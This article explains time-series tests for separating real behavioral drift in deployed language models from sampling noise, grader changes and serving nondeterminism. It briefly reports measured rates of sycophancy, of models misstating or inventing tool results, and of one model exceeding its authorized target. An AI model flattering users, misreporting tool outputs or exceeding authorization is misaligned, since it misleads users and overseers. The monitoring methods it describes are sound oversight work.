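# Telling behavioral drift from noise when monitoring deployed language models

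## What is measured, and where the variation comes from

Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how a deployed language model responds to the same inputs. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate replies, and it is deployed when people or other software use it through a chat product or a programming interface (API). The companies that run these models, and outsiders who depend on them, count how often certain behaviors occur. These include refusals, where the model declines a request; sycophancy, where it flatters users or agrees with them against the evidence; and tool misuse, where it uses search, code or other software in ways nobody authorized, or misreports what the software returned. The behavior rate is the share of responses in a period that show a given behavior.

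Behavior rates vary from day to day even when nobody has changed the model, so a run of high rates may reflect a change in the model or just noise. Economists have long had the same problem with series such as inflation and output, and time-series econometrics has tests for it. Many of these tests use residuals. The analyst fits a simple description to the series, subtracts it, and checks whether the remainder has a pattern.

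The running example is a team that collects 500 responses a day from a chat model and records the share that are refusals. On a typical day, 25 are refusals, a rate of 5 percent. One morning the rate is 6.4 percent.

### Fixed probes and production traffic

The team can get its 500 responses by sending the model the same set of prompts every day (fixed probes) or by drawing a random sample of real user requests (production traffic). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy both ways. In the offline evaluation on a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052, a drop of 64 percent. In early online measurement on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. Both methods show a drop of roughly the same size here, though they measure different things.

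Fixed probes use the same inputs every time, so a change in users' requests cannot affect the measured rate. However, a probe is usually a single question with no history, and *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) showed that the same prompt can get different responses in that form than in a logged-in user's session. Probe results could therefore stay flat even when the product has changed for users. Production traffic covers what users actually encounter, but its mix of requests changes over time.

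A grader, often another language model working from written instructions, decides whether each response shows the behavior. The instructions affect the measured rate even for refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had graders sort responses to harmful prompts into refusal, partial answer and compliance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1 percent of the time, partially answered 10.9 percent and complied 5.9 percent, so its "refusal rate" is 83 or 94 percent depending on whether partial answers count as refusals.

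For sycophancy, a grader typically scores each response, and the team can average the scores or use a cutoff to turn them into a rate. Tool misuse takes several forms. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a grader to look for misstated tool outputs and invented tool-backed results in ChatGPT conversations. The grader found them in 65 of every 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 and about 207 for GPT-5.4. Rates can be far higher on fixed tests designed to provoke misbehavior. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

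### Where the variation comes from

**Random token sampling.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z_i for every possible next token i, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of an invented customer-support agent with four possible next moves. At T = 1 it looks up the order with probability 0.637 and denies the request with probability 0.019; at T = 2 these become 0.453 and 0.079. So the same message from the same customer could lead to a lookup one day and a denial the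 next. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one early draw can determine the rest of the reply.

Refusals vary in this way too. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the twenty tries for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts. For most prompts the label never changed, which matters for the arithmetic below.

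**Serving nondeterminism.** Larsen found that 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and the same prompt should give the same reply. Some of these changes came from inconsistent grading, and the rest probably came from the system that serves the model.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a very slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last bit can swap the ranking of two candidate tokens with nearly equal scores. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company's researchers asked one large open model about the physicist Richard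 Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers substituted arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can also change responses significantly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that successive requests to a commercial API probably go to different GPUs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which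 could matter at ordinary temperatures as well as at temperature zero. It is less clear how much these effects change a refusal rate, since 80 differently worded biographies of Feynman may contain no refusals.

**Changes in weights or system prompt.** A provider can retrain a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or swap in a different model. Chauvin and colleagues write that a provider might do so to respond to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), to save money with a compressed version, or to use a lighter model at peak hours. A provider can also leave the weights alone and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic found that its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had regressed in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and fixed most of the problem by updating the system prompt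 of its claude.ai product. Probes sent through the API without that prompt would not have shown the improvement.

Many products also contain a router that picks which model answers. OpenAI continuously trains GPT-5's router on signals such as users switching models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that send some queries to an older model, in under 5 percent of sessions on average, and said it was working to reduce false positives. A continuously trained router is a more plausible source of gradual change than new weights or system prompts, which tend to arrive all at once.

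**Changes in the request mix.** Users ask about different things during exam season, after a news event, or once a product gains a new feature. If they send more requests that the model usually refuses, the refusal rate in production traffic rises even if the model hasn't changed.

**Changes in the grader.** A team may update its grader's instructions or the model behind it. When Larsen regraded the same Llama responses with a different grader, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 32 to 27.3 percent. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns of drift in both production traffic and its own processing and evaluation pipelines.

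### A decomposition

All of this fits into one line:

y_t = μ + m_t + c_t + e_t

- t is the period, here the day.
- y_t is the measured behavior rate on day t, and the only quantity in the line that the team observes.
- μ (mu) is the baseline, the average rate over a reference period when the system was behaving normally.
- m_t is the model-behavior term: how far the deployed system's tendency to refuse the same inputs on day t lies above or below its baseline.
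- c_t is the combined effect of confounders, meaning anything other than the model's behavior that moves the measured rate.
- e_t is sampling noise, the variation that arises because the team drew only finitely many random responses. It averages zero, and if the responses are independent draws, its value on one day has no bearing on its value the next.

The 6.4 percent morning might be 5.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6, or it might be 5.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.4.

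Token sampling and batch effects that differ from one request to the next belong in e_t. New weights, a new system prompt, a retrained router and a permanent move to different hardware belong in m_t, since each changes how the system responds to the same inputs. The request mix and the grader belong in c_t. Fixed probes remove the request mix from c_t but not the grader. Some effect of server load may also remain if the team runs its probes at a busy hour one week and a quiet one the next.

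Adding the terms is a simplification because m_t and c_t can interact. For example, if a model has become stricter about medical questions, the measured change will be larger on days when many people ask them. The sum is probably close enough for changes of a point or two.

The size of e_t is the one thing here that theory supplies in advance. For n independent responses with refusal probability p, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling noise) is

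√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.0097

or about 0.97 percentage points. With m_t and c_t both at zero, the measured rate would fall between roughly 4 and 6 percent on two days out of three.

This figure suits a random sample of production traffic, where chance also determines which requests the team draws. For fixed probes, it is an upper bound on the standard error. Suppose the model never refuses 450 of the 500 prompts and refuses each of the other 50 half the time. The average is still 5 percent, but the standard error falls to 0.71 points. If the model always refused the same 25 prompts and never the others, there would be no sampling noise. Larsen's finding that most prompts keep one label suggests that the standard error for real probe sets is below the upper bound. The calculations that follow use 0.97 points.

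### Drift, residuals and white noise in numbers

The invented series below, in percent, all contain the same sampling noise. The second adds a drift of 0.4 points a day. The third adds a 3-point step change (a lasting change that happens all at once) on day 5.

| Series | Day 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | −0.04 |
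| Drift | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.21 |
| Step | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.42 |

A residual is a measurement minus the value a fitted model predicts for it. The simplest fitted model is a constant, the average of the series. The steady series averages 5.0, and its residuals are 0.2, 1.4, −0.8, −0.6, 0.2, 1.2, −0.4 and −1.2. The drifting series averages 6.4, and its residuals are −1.2, 0.4, −1.4, −0.8, 0.4, 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the first four residuals in the drifting series are negative, and all of the last four are positive. Residuals depend on which model the analyst fits, and subtracting a rising straight line instead of the average would have removed most of that pattern.

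Autocorrelation puts a number on such runs. It is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, and the lag is the number of periods between them. Writing u_t for the residual on day t, the usual estimate at lag 1 is

r_1 = (u_1u_2 + u_2u_3 + … + u_7u_8) / (u_1² + u_2² + … + u_8²)

The lag-1 autocorrelation, r_1, is positive when high days tend to follow high days. White noise is a series with constant mean and variance and no autocorrelation at any lag. If m_t and c_t were constant, y_t would be white noise around μ. But over eight days, r_1 for white noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√8, or 0.35, so none of the figures in the table is good evidence by itself.

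### False alarms and power

A test is a rule for raising an alarm. Suppose the team raises one when the day's rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 5 percent, that is, below 3.1 or above 6.9 percent. If the rate varies only through sampling noise, this rule still raises an alarm on about one day in twenty. These are false alarms, and the false-alarm probability that the team accepts in advance, here 5 percent, is the significance level. The 6.4 percent rate measured that morning is within the limits, so it does not raise an alarm.

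Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a stated size. If the true refusal rate rises by a fifth, from 5 to 6 percent, the rule has about a 20 percent chance of catching the change on any given day. The power is about 53 percent at a true rate of 7 percent, and it passes the conventional target of 80 percent only at a true rate of about 8 percent. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. The team can increase the power by combining data from several days, as most of the tests from econometrics do.

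An alarm also doesn't identify what changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring in general terms as computing a score for each interaction and raising an alarm when a statistic built from the scores crosses a threshold. Xie lists the prompts, the model, the tools and the refusal policy among the places where drift may enter. Drift in any of them can trigger the alarm, but the team that saw 6.4 percent one morning wants to know about the model. The team has only the series y_1 to y_n and can't directly observe any term on the right-hand side of the decomposition. Which of m_t, c_t and e_t can it tell apart with a test on that series?

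## What tests for leftover structure can and cannot show

With fixed probes, a test on the series can separate e_t from m_t and c_t, but not m_t from c_t. Both results follow from the form sampling noise must take if the responses are independent draws.

### Why sampling noise should be white

Suppose the team sends the same N prompts every day for n days, with one reply per prompt, and the model refuses prompt i with probability p_i. Let Y_it be 1 if the reply to prompt i on day t is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The sampling noise on day t is then

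e_t = (1/N) Σ_i (Y_it − p_i)

The noise has mean zero because each Y_it has mean p_i. Its variance is (1/N²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i), which is the same every day because the prompts are the same. Noise on different days comes from different draws, so it is uncorrelated across days. A series with these properties is white noise. The argument requires only that every reply is a fresh draw and each p_i stays constant, so it works even if the p_i are very unequal.

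Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question many times independently, unlike people, who cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. So if the residuals of a fixed-probe series show a pattern from day to day, something besides sampling probably produced it. This inference is much weaker for production traffic, where the request mix also changes.

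Independence is still an assumption about the provider's software, which the team can't inspect. Runs would not be independent if, for example, the provider stored a reply and returned it when the same prompt arrived again. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, looked for dependence among repeated runs of coding problems on 14 models, with five runs per problem and prompt version. Pass rates for the first through fifth runs differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Among problems with mixed results, runs with adjacent numbers agreed 49.7 percent of the time and other pairs 51.9 percent. These results are mildly reassuring, but each model's runs went to the provider as batch jobs, in which the order of processing was unknown. The checks could not have detected drift over the hours of a job, or a cached reply that was returned all five times. Zhou and colleagues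 suggest timestamping requests or interleaving them.

The p_i can also change while the model's version number stays the same. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, lists batching, quantization (storing weights at lower precision), safety layers and routing as things a provider can change without updating the version number. A lasting change of this kind belongs in m_t.

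### Durbin-Watson

The Durbin-Watson test, which dates from 1950, compares each residual with the one before it:

d = Σ_{t=2..n} (u_t − u_{t−1})² / Σ_{t=1..n} u_t²

If neighboring residuals are similar, the differences between them are small and d is low. Expanding the square gives d ≈ 2(1 − r_1), where r_1 is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals. So d is near 2 when there is no lag-1 autocorrelation, near 0 when r_1 is strongly positive, and near 4 when r_1 is strongly negative.

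For the drifting series from the previous section, after subtracting its average of 6.4 percent, the calculation runs as follows.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual u_t | −1.2 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| u_t² | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1.96 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 8.00 |
| u_t × u_{t−1} | | −0.48 | −0.56 | 1.12 | −0.32 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.12 | 1.68 |
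| (u_t − u_{t−1})² | | 2.56 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 11.16 |

So r_1 = 1.68/8.00 = 0.21 and d = 11.16/8.00 = 1.40. The approximation d ≈ 2(1 − r_1) gives 1.58. The gap comes from the first and last residuals, which each appear in only one difference, and it shrinks as the series gets longer.

A d of 1.40 over eight days is not low enough to raise an alarm in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The null hypothesis, which the team keeps unless the evidence against it is strong, is that there is no lag-1 autocorrelation. If the team has fitted only a constant and the noise is independent and normal (bell-shaped), d has mean 2 and standard deviation √(4(n − 2)/(n² − 1)), which is 0.62 for eight days. The test therefore raises an alarm only when d is below about 1.0. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression VI* mentions a traditional rule of thumb that treats values below about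 1.5 as suspicious, whatever the sample size. A team using that rule would raise an alarm at 1.40, although a steady series produces a value that low or lower about one time in six.

When the fitted model contains explanatory variables, the threshold for the Durbin-Watson statistic d depends on their values, and the published tables give only bounds. The Stata manual entry *regress postestimation time series* gives the example of 30 observations and three fitted coefficients. The test rejects the null hypothesis if d is below 1.284, does not reject it if d is above 1.567, and is inconclusive in between.

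The test also uses only lag 1, so it can miss a pattern that appears mainly at other lags. It is invalid if the fitted model predicts today's rate from yesterday's, because this pushes d toward 2 and hides the autocorrelation. Proïa (2013) writes in *Testing for Residual Correlation of Any Order in the Autoregressive Process* that Malinvaud pointed this out, followed shortly by Nerlove and Wallis. Further tests for such models appeared in the 1970s, including the next two.

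### Breusch-Godfrey

The Breusch-Godfrey test covers several lags at once and remains valid when the fitted model includes past rates. The analyst fits the original model, takes its residuals, and runs a second regression:

u_t = a + γ_1 u_{t−1} + … + γ_p u_{t−p} + (the original explanatory variables) + error

The null hypothesis is that γ_1 to γ_p are all zero. The test statistic is nR², where R² is the share of the residuals' variance that the second regression explains. If the null is true and n is large, nR² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With one lag, the test rejects the null at the 5 percent level when nR² exceeds 3.84. For the drifting refusal series, nR² is 0.35, so the test does not reject the null.

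The second regression needs residuals from before day 1, which don't exist. According to Stata's documentation, dropping the first days can produce too many false alarms in small samples. Stata fills the gaps with zeros by default, and the 0.35 above was calculated the same way. The test is also unreliable when the noise has calm and volatile spells. A refusal rate could become more volatile for a week if rate limits cut the probes from 500 a day to 100.

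A model can also absorb the drift that a residual test is meant to detect. In Stata's worked example, a regression of consumption on government wages from 1920 to 1941 leaves strongly autocorrelated residuals, with a Durbin-Watson d of 0.32 and a Breusch-Godfrey p-value of 0.0013. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the errors are not autocorrelated.) Adding the previous two years' consumption to the model raises the p-value to 0.75. This may be a sensible repair for an economist, but it could be a mistake for a team monitoring refusals, because a model that predicts each day's refusal rate from the last few days' rates will follow a slow upward drift and leave very little of it in the residuals.

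### Ljung-Box

The Ljung-Box test adds up the squared autocorrelations at lags 1 to m:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ_{k=1..m} r_k² / (n − k)

The null hypothesis is that the autocorrelations at all m lags are zero. Q is the sum of the squared autocorrelations, each divided by its variance under white noise, which Dufour (2008) gives as (n − k)/(n(n + 2)) for r_k. If the null is true, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Weisstein notes in *Ljung-Box Test* that when the residuals come from a model that uses past values, analysts commonly subtract the number of autoregressive and moving-average coefficients from m. A constant doesn't count, so the refusal series keeps all m degrees of freedom. With m = 1, its Q is 8 × 10 × 0.21²/7 = 0.50, again far below 3.84.

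Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*, proposed these weights to correct an older statistic, n Σ r_k², which was too small in short series. In their simulations with 100 observations and 30 lags, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent, the older test raised false alarms 1.7 percent of the time and the new one 7.2 percent. With 10 lags, the new test's rate was 5.0 percent.

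The choice of m also affects power. The test misses patterns at longer lags if m is too small, and MathWorks warns that one real correlation can get lost among many that are just noise if m is too large. In the Python statistics library statsmodels, *ARDLResults.test_serial_correlation* defaults to the smaller of 10 and a fifth of the number of observations, which gives 10 lags for 90 days of data and one lag for eight days.

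Even with a good choice of m, the test covers so many patterns that it can miss a particular one more often than a test designed for it. Ljung and Box fitted a model with one autoregressive term to simulated series that had two. In one setting with 100 observations, a test aimed at the missing term detected it 59.7 percent of the time, while Q with 10 lags detected it about 29 percent of the time. They advised using a specific test whenever the likely kind of misfit is known.

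### How slow drift becomes autocorrelation

All three tests grew out of work on errors that carry over from one period to the next. A refusal rate can drift without such errors, because its average can move while the noise stays independent. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* describes the test as suitable for a series with a constant mean. A drifting series violates that condition, but the changing mean itself shows up as autocorrelation.

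Suppose the true rate moves in a straight line by a total of D over the series, the sampling noise has variance s², and the team has subtracted only the average. Each residual is then the noise plus the true rate's deviation from its midpoint. These deviations are spread evenly over a range of width D, so their variance is D²/12, and the residuals have variance of about s² + D²/12.

On two neighboring days the noise is unrelated, so it adds nothing to the covariance. The line is in nearly the same place on both days, so it adds almost the full D²/12. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

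r_1 ≈ q/(1 + q), where q = D²/(12 s²)

With 500 responses a day and a 5 percent refusal rate, s² is 0.95 in squared percentage points. A total drift of 1 point gives q = 0.09 and r_1 ≈ 0.08. A drift of 2 points gives 0.26 and a drift of 3 points gives 0.44. Over 90 days, the r_1 of white noise stays within about ±0.21 in 95 percent of cases. So a rise from 5 to 6 percent over three months, a fifth more refusals, would usually go unnoticed in r_1, and even a rise to 7 percent would be a fairly close call. (Tests aimed at a trend do better on the same data.)

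The formula assumes a long series. For the eight-day example, where the line rises by 2.8 points, it predicts about 0.41, but the measured value is 0.21. Part of this gap arose because the noise happened to fall while the line rose.

The line also moves very little over two or three days, so slow drift produces almost the same autocorrelation at every short lag. Adding lags to the Ljung-Box test should therefore help detect drift, up to a point. The usual warning about too many lags applies more to correlations that fade quickly.

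Real drift can be too small for autocorrelation tests to detect. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measured non-randomness in language models' token probabilities and ran preregistered checks on the results. The Durbin-Watson check found only weak negative autocorrelation, which was negligible in transformers, the standard type of language model. But a regression on generation order found an upward slope of about 0.000015 per step, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴. The paper attributes the slope to changes in hardware state or numerical precision during long runs, which is plausible, but the regression can't establish the cause.

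### The dispersion test

Durbin-Watson, Breusch-Godfrey and Ljung-Box make no use of the fact that theory supplies the size of the sampling noise. If every residual were twice as large, d, nR² and Q would stay the same. The dispersion test uses the size, by comparing the variance between days with the variance that repeated draws within a day would produce:

X² = Σ_t (y_t − ȳ)² / s²

Here ȳ is the average of the daily rates. The null hypothesis is that the daily rates differ only because each is an independent draw with known variance s². Under this hypothesis, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Values well above n − 1 mean the days differ by more than sampling can explain.

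The difficulty is to get s² right. For fixed probes the binomial formula p(1 − p)/N gives only an upper bound, and the exact variance is

s² = (1/N²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) = (p̄(1 − p̄) − V)/N

where p̄ is the average refusal probability and V is the variance of the p_i across prompts. The more unequal the prompts, the smaller the noise. Wang calls the part that remains prediction noise, as opposed to the data noise that comes from choosing questions, and notes that only prediction noise matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions.

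Real prompts differ greatly in how likely a model is to pass them. In the coding experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 percent of problems. For the fixed problem set, an interval from the binomial formula was typically 1.96 times too wide, so the true variance was about a quarter of the binomial figure. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents act within their authorization, repeated 15 pairs of scenarios five times on each of two models. The outcome was the same every time for 80 percent of pairs with one model and 93 percent with the other.

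Refusals have the same uneven pattern. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 tries had the same label. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. A probe set full of copyright requests would therefore be much noisier than one about self-harm. The share of prompts that changed label across five seeds also rose with temperature, from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

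Measuring s² is safer than assuming it. Zhou and colleagues run each prompt R times and average R/(R − 1) × p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) over the prompts, where p̂_i is the observed pass rate for prompt i. With two tries per prompt, this average is half the share of prompts whose two labels disagree. In the earlier example, the model never refuses 450 prompts and refuses the other 50 half the time, so about 25 of the 500 pairs, or 5 percent, would disagree each day. Half of that is 0.025, and dividing by 500 gives s² = 0.00005, or 0.50 in squared percentage points, compared with 0.95 from the binomial formula.

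The next table shows the results of all the tests on the three invented series from the previous section. The last two columns show the dispersion test with each value of s².

| Series | Durbin-Watson d | Breusch-Godfrey, 1 lag | Ljung-Box, 1 lag | X², s² = 0.95 | X², s² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.84 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Drift | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Step | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 24.1 | 45.8 |
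| Alarm at the 5 percent level | below about 1.0 | above 3.84 | above 3.84 | above 14.1 | above 14.1 |

None of the autocorrelation tests gives a significant result, even for the 3-point step. The dispersion test detects the step with either value of s². It detects the drift only with the measured value, so a team relying on the binomial formula would have missed the drift. Eight days is a very short series, and the chi-squared thresholds for Breusch-Godfrey and Ljung-Box are rough at that length.

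X² does not depend on the order of the days, so it misses the most obvious sign of drift, which is that high values come late. But it can detect variation that has no order. If server load shifted all of one day's replies in the same direction, and the shifts on different days were unrelated, the series would still be white noise, with no autocorrelation to detect. Its variance would exceed s², though, so X² would tend to be too high.

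Caching could make the dispersion test completely misleading. If the provider stores a reply for a few hours, both of a day's tries return the same text, their labels always match, and the estimate of s² is close to zero. Ordinary sampling noise between days then looks very large by comparison.

The counting method can also have a large effect. *The Dice Roll Method* reports that, in one dataset, the variance of brand counts across repeated answers to one prompt was 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean, depending on the model. Purely random, independent events would give a ratio of 1. In another dataset, the ratio was 0.94 with one way of extracting the brands and 2.37 with a later extraction from the same answers.

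### What an alarm establishes

When one of these tests raises an alarm on a fixed-probe series, and it isn't a false alarm, the series is not just a constant plus independent noise of the assumed kind. The model may have changed, the grader may have changed, or the draws may not have been independent. For the dispersion test, the value of s² may also have been wrong. Stata similarly warns economists that a significant Durbin-Watson result does not necessarily mean that the errors carry over from one period to the next, since other faults in the fitted model can produce it.

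More data of the same kind would not show whether the model or the grader changed. The series y_1 to y_n is the same whether m_t rises by 0.4 points a day while c_t stays at zero, or the model never changes and c_t rises by 0.4 points a day because the grader becomes more likely to label replies as refusals. Every statistic computed from the series is therefore also the same, however large n is. To tell the two cases apart, the team needs a second measurement, such as new grades for the old replies.

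The tests also give little information about the shape of a change. Below are approximate autocorrelations, calculated after subtracting the average, for three invented 90-day series with the same sampling noise (s² = 0.95).

| What happens to the true rate | Lag 1 | Lag 3 | Lag 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise of 2 points in total | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Step of 1.15 points halfway through | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
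| Weekly cycle, up to 1.15 points above and below the average | 0.25 | −0.36 | 0.38 |

The Durbin-Watson statistic would be about 1.5 for the weekly cycle, the slow trend and the sudden step. Checking autocorrelation at more lags distinguishes the weekly cycle, which may have nothing to do with the model, but the results for the trend and the step are still nearly identical. A plot of the daily rates would probably be more useful here than another test.

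The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. A change in the model and a change in the grader can cancel out. The test also can't detect a model update made the night before day 1, because the average that the team subtracts already includes its effect. Most often, though, the test has too little power. The drift and the step in the eight-day table were real, and the three autocorrelation tests missed both. If the team is mainly worried about a slow rise in refusals, it can give up some of this generality and test directly for a changing average.

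## Tests designed for a changing average

Tests for a changing average share the null hypothesis that the true rate is the same every day and the noise is independent. If noise carries over from day to day, the thresholds need to be corrected. The tests differ in the kind of change they suit and in what the team learns from an alarm.

All of them can be written in terms of the cumulative sum of the residuals. With u_t as the rate on day t minus the average of the whole series, the sum is

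S_t = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_t

S_t always returns to zero on the last day, because the residuals add up to zero. If the true rate is constant, S_t fluctuates around zero until then. If the rate rises, the early residuals are mostly negative and the late ones mostly positive, so S_t falls well below zero and then climbs back.

### Regression on time

The simplest test fits a straight line, y_t = a + bt + error. The estimated slope and its standard error are

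b̂ = Σ(t − t̄)u_t / Σ(t − t̄)²

SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the middle of the period and s² is the variance of the sampling noise. The team raises an alarm when b̂ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Over 90 days, Σ(t − t̄)² is 90 × (90² − 1)/12, or about 60,700. With 500 responses a day and s = 0.975 points, the standard error of the slope is 0.0040 points a day, or 0.35 points between the first day and the last. If the true refusal rate rises from 5 to 6 percent over that period, the estimated slope will average 2.8 standard errors above zero, and the test will detect the rise about 80 percent of the time.

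This test suits a steady change in one direction. It estimates the slope with a margin of error, here about ±0.7 points for the total rise, so the team can see how large the drift could be even when there is no alarm.

### The CUSUM of residuals

Brown, Durbin and Evans introduced the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test in 1975 for regressions whose coefficients might change at an unknown time. Their version compares each day's rate with the average of all earlier days:

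w_t = (y_t − ȳ_{t−1}) / √(1 + 1/(t − 1))

The denominator gives these "recursive residuals" the same variance on every day. After the rate rises, the average of the earlier days lags behind it, so the w_t tend to be positive and their sum climbs. The test raises an alarm if the sum, divided by s, ever leaves the band

±0.948 × √(n − 1) × (1 + 2(t − 1)/(n − 1))

Ploberger and Krämer (1992), in *The CUSUM Test with OLS Residuals*, showed that residuals from an ordinary least squares (OLS) fit to the whole series also work. The statistic is the largest value of |S_t|/(s√n), and the 5 percent threshold is 1.358. For the 90-day refusal series, the test raises an alarm if S_t ever gets more than 12.6 points from zero. A 1-point step on day 46 would take S_t to −22.5 on average, and a steady 1-point rise would take it to about −11.

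Ploberger and Krämer found neither version uniformly better. According to Stata's *estat sbcusum*, their simulations favored recursive residuals for early changes and ordinary residuals for late ones. A team reviewing the past quarter probably cares more about late changes. (Using a CUSUM as a running alarm is a different problem, with different thresholds.)

The CUSUM test doesn't require specifying in advance how the average might change, and the plot of S_t gives some idea of when a change happened. If the average shifts in a single step, |S_t| tends to peak on the day of the step. If the average rises steadily, |S_t| peaks near the middle of the period, even though nothing special happened that day.

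The CUSUM of squares, which adds up squared residuals, is a poor choice here. Ploberger and Krämer (1990), in *The Local Power of the CUSUM and CUSUM of Squares Tests*, showed that for a wide class of small changes it raises an alarm no more often than it would with no change.

### The Nyblom test

The Nyblom test averages the squares of the cumulative sums instead of taking the largest one:

L = Σ S_t² / (n²s²)

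The 5 percent threshold is 0.470, which Hansen (1992) suggests remembering as one half. The test is approximately the most powerful one for small changes when the average follows a martingale, meaning that its next move can't be predicted from its past. One example is a random walk, where the average takes a small random step every day. A continuously retrained router could plausibly move a refusal rate this way. A single break at an unknown date is another example of a martingale.

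An alarm from this test doesn't give the date, direction or size of the change. Hansen says that other methods are needed to date a break. The threshold comes from theory for long series, but it seems adequate for 90 days. Hansen simulated 2,000 stable series modeled on US output growth from 1889 to 1987, and tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 10 percent had actual rates close to that.

### The sup-F test for one break

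Sometimes the team knows when a change might have happened, for example because the provider announced an update on day 40. It can then compare the averages before and after that day with an ordinary F-test:

F_k = (SSR_0 − SSR_k) / (SSR_k/(n − 2))

SSR_0 is the sum of squared residuals around a single average, and SSR_k is the sum around separate averages for days 1 to k and days k + 1 to n. With 90 days of data, the 5 percent threshold is about 3.9.

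If the date of the change is unknown, the team can calculate F_k for every possible day and take the largest. Quandt proposed this in 1960, but nobody had a usable threshold for it until around 1990. The largest of many F values tends to be higher than a typical one, so the threshold has to be higher too. Analysts usually leave out the first and last 15 percent of days, where one of the two averages would be based on very little data. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives a 5 percent threshold of 8.68 with 15 percent left out at each end, and 9.71 with only 5 percent left out. In a 90-day series, leaving out 15 percent means the test cannot date a change to about the last two weeks.

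Hansen warns against picking the day where the rate seems to jump on a plot and then testing for a change there with the ordinary threshold. That threshold doesn't apply when the date was chosen from the same data.

The sup-F test suits one abrupt, lasting change. It gives the team a date for the change and the average before and after it, but the date can depend heavily on what else is in the model. For example, Stata's *estat sbsingle* tests a model of the US federal funds rate over 222 quarters. When every coefficient may change, the estimated break is in late 1980, with a p-value of 0.044. When only the constant may change, the estimated date moves to early 2001 and the result is no longer significant. This problem doesn't arise for a refusal series if the model contains only an average.

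### Bai-Perron for several breaks

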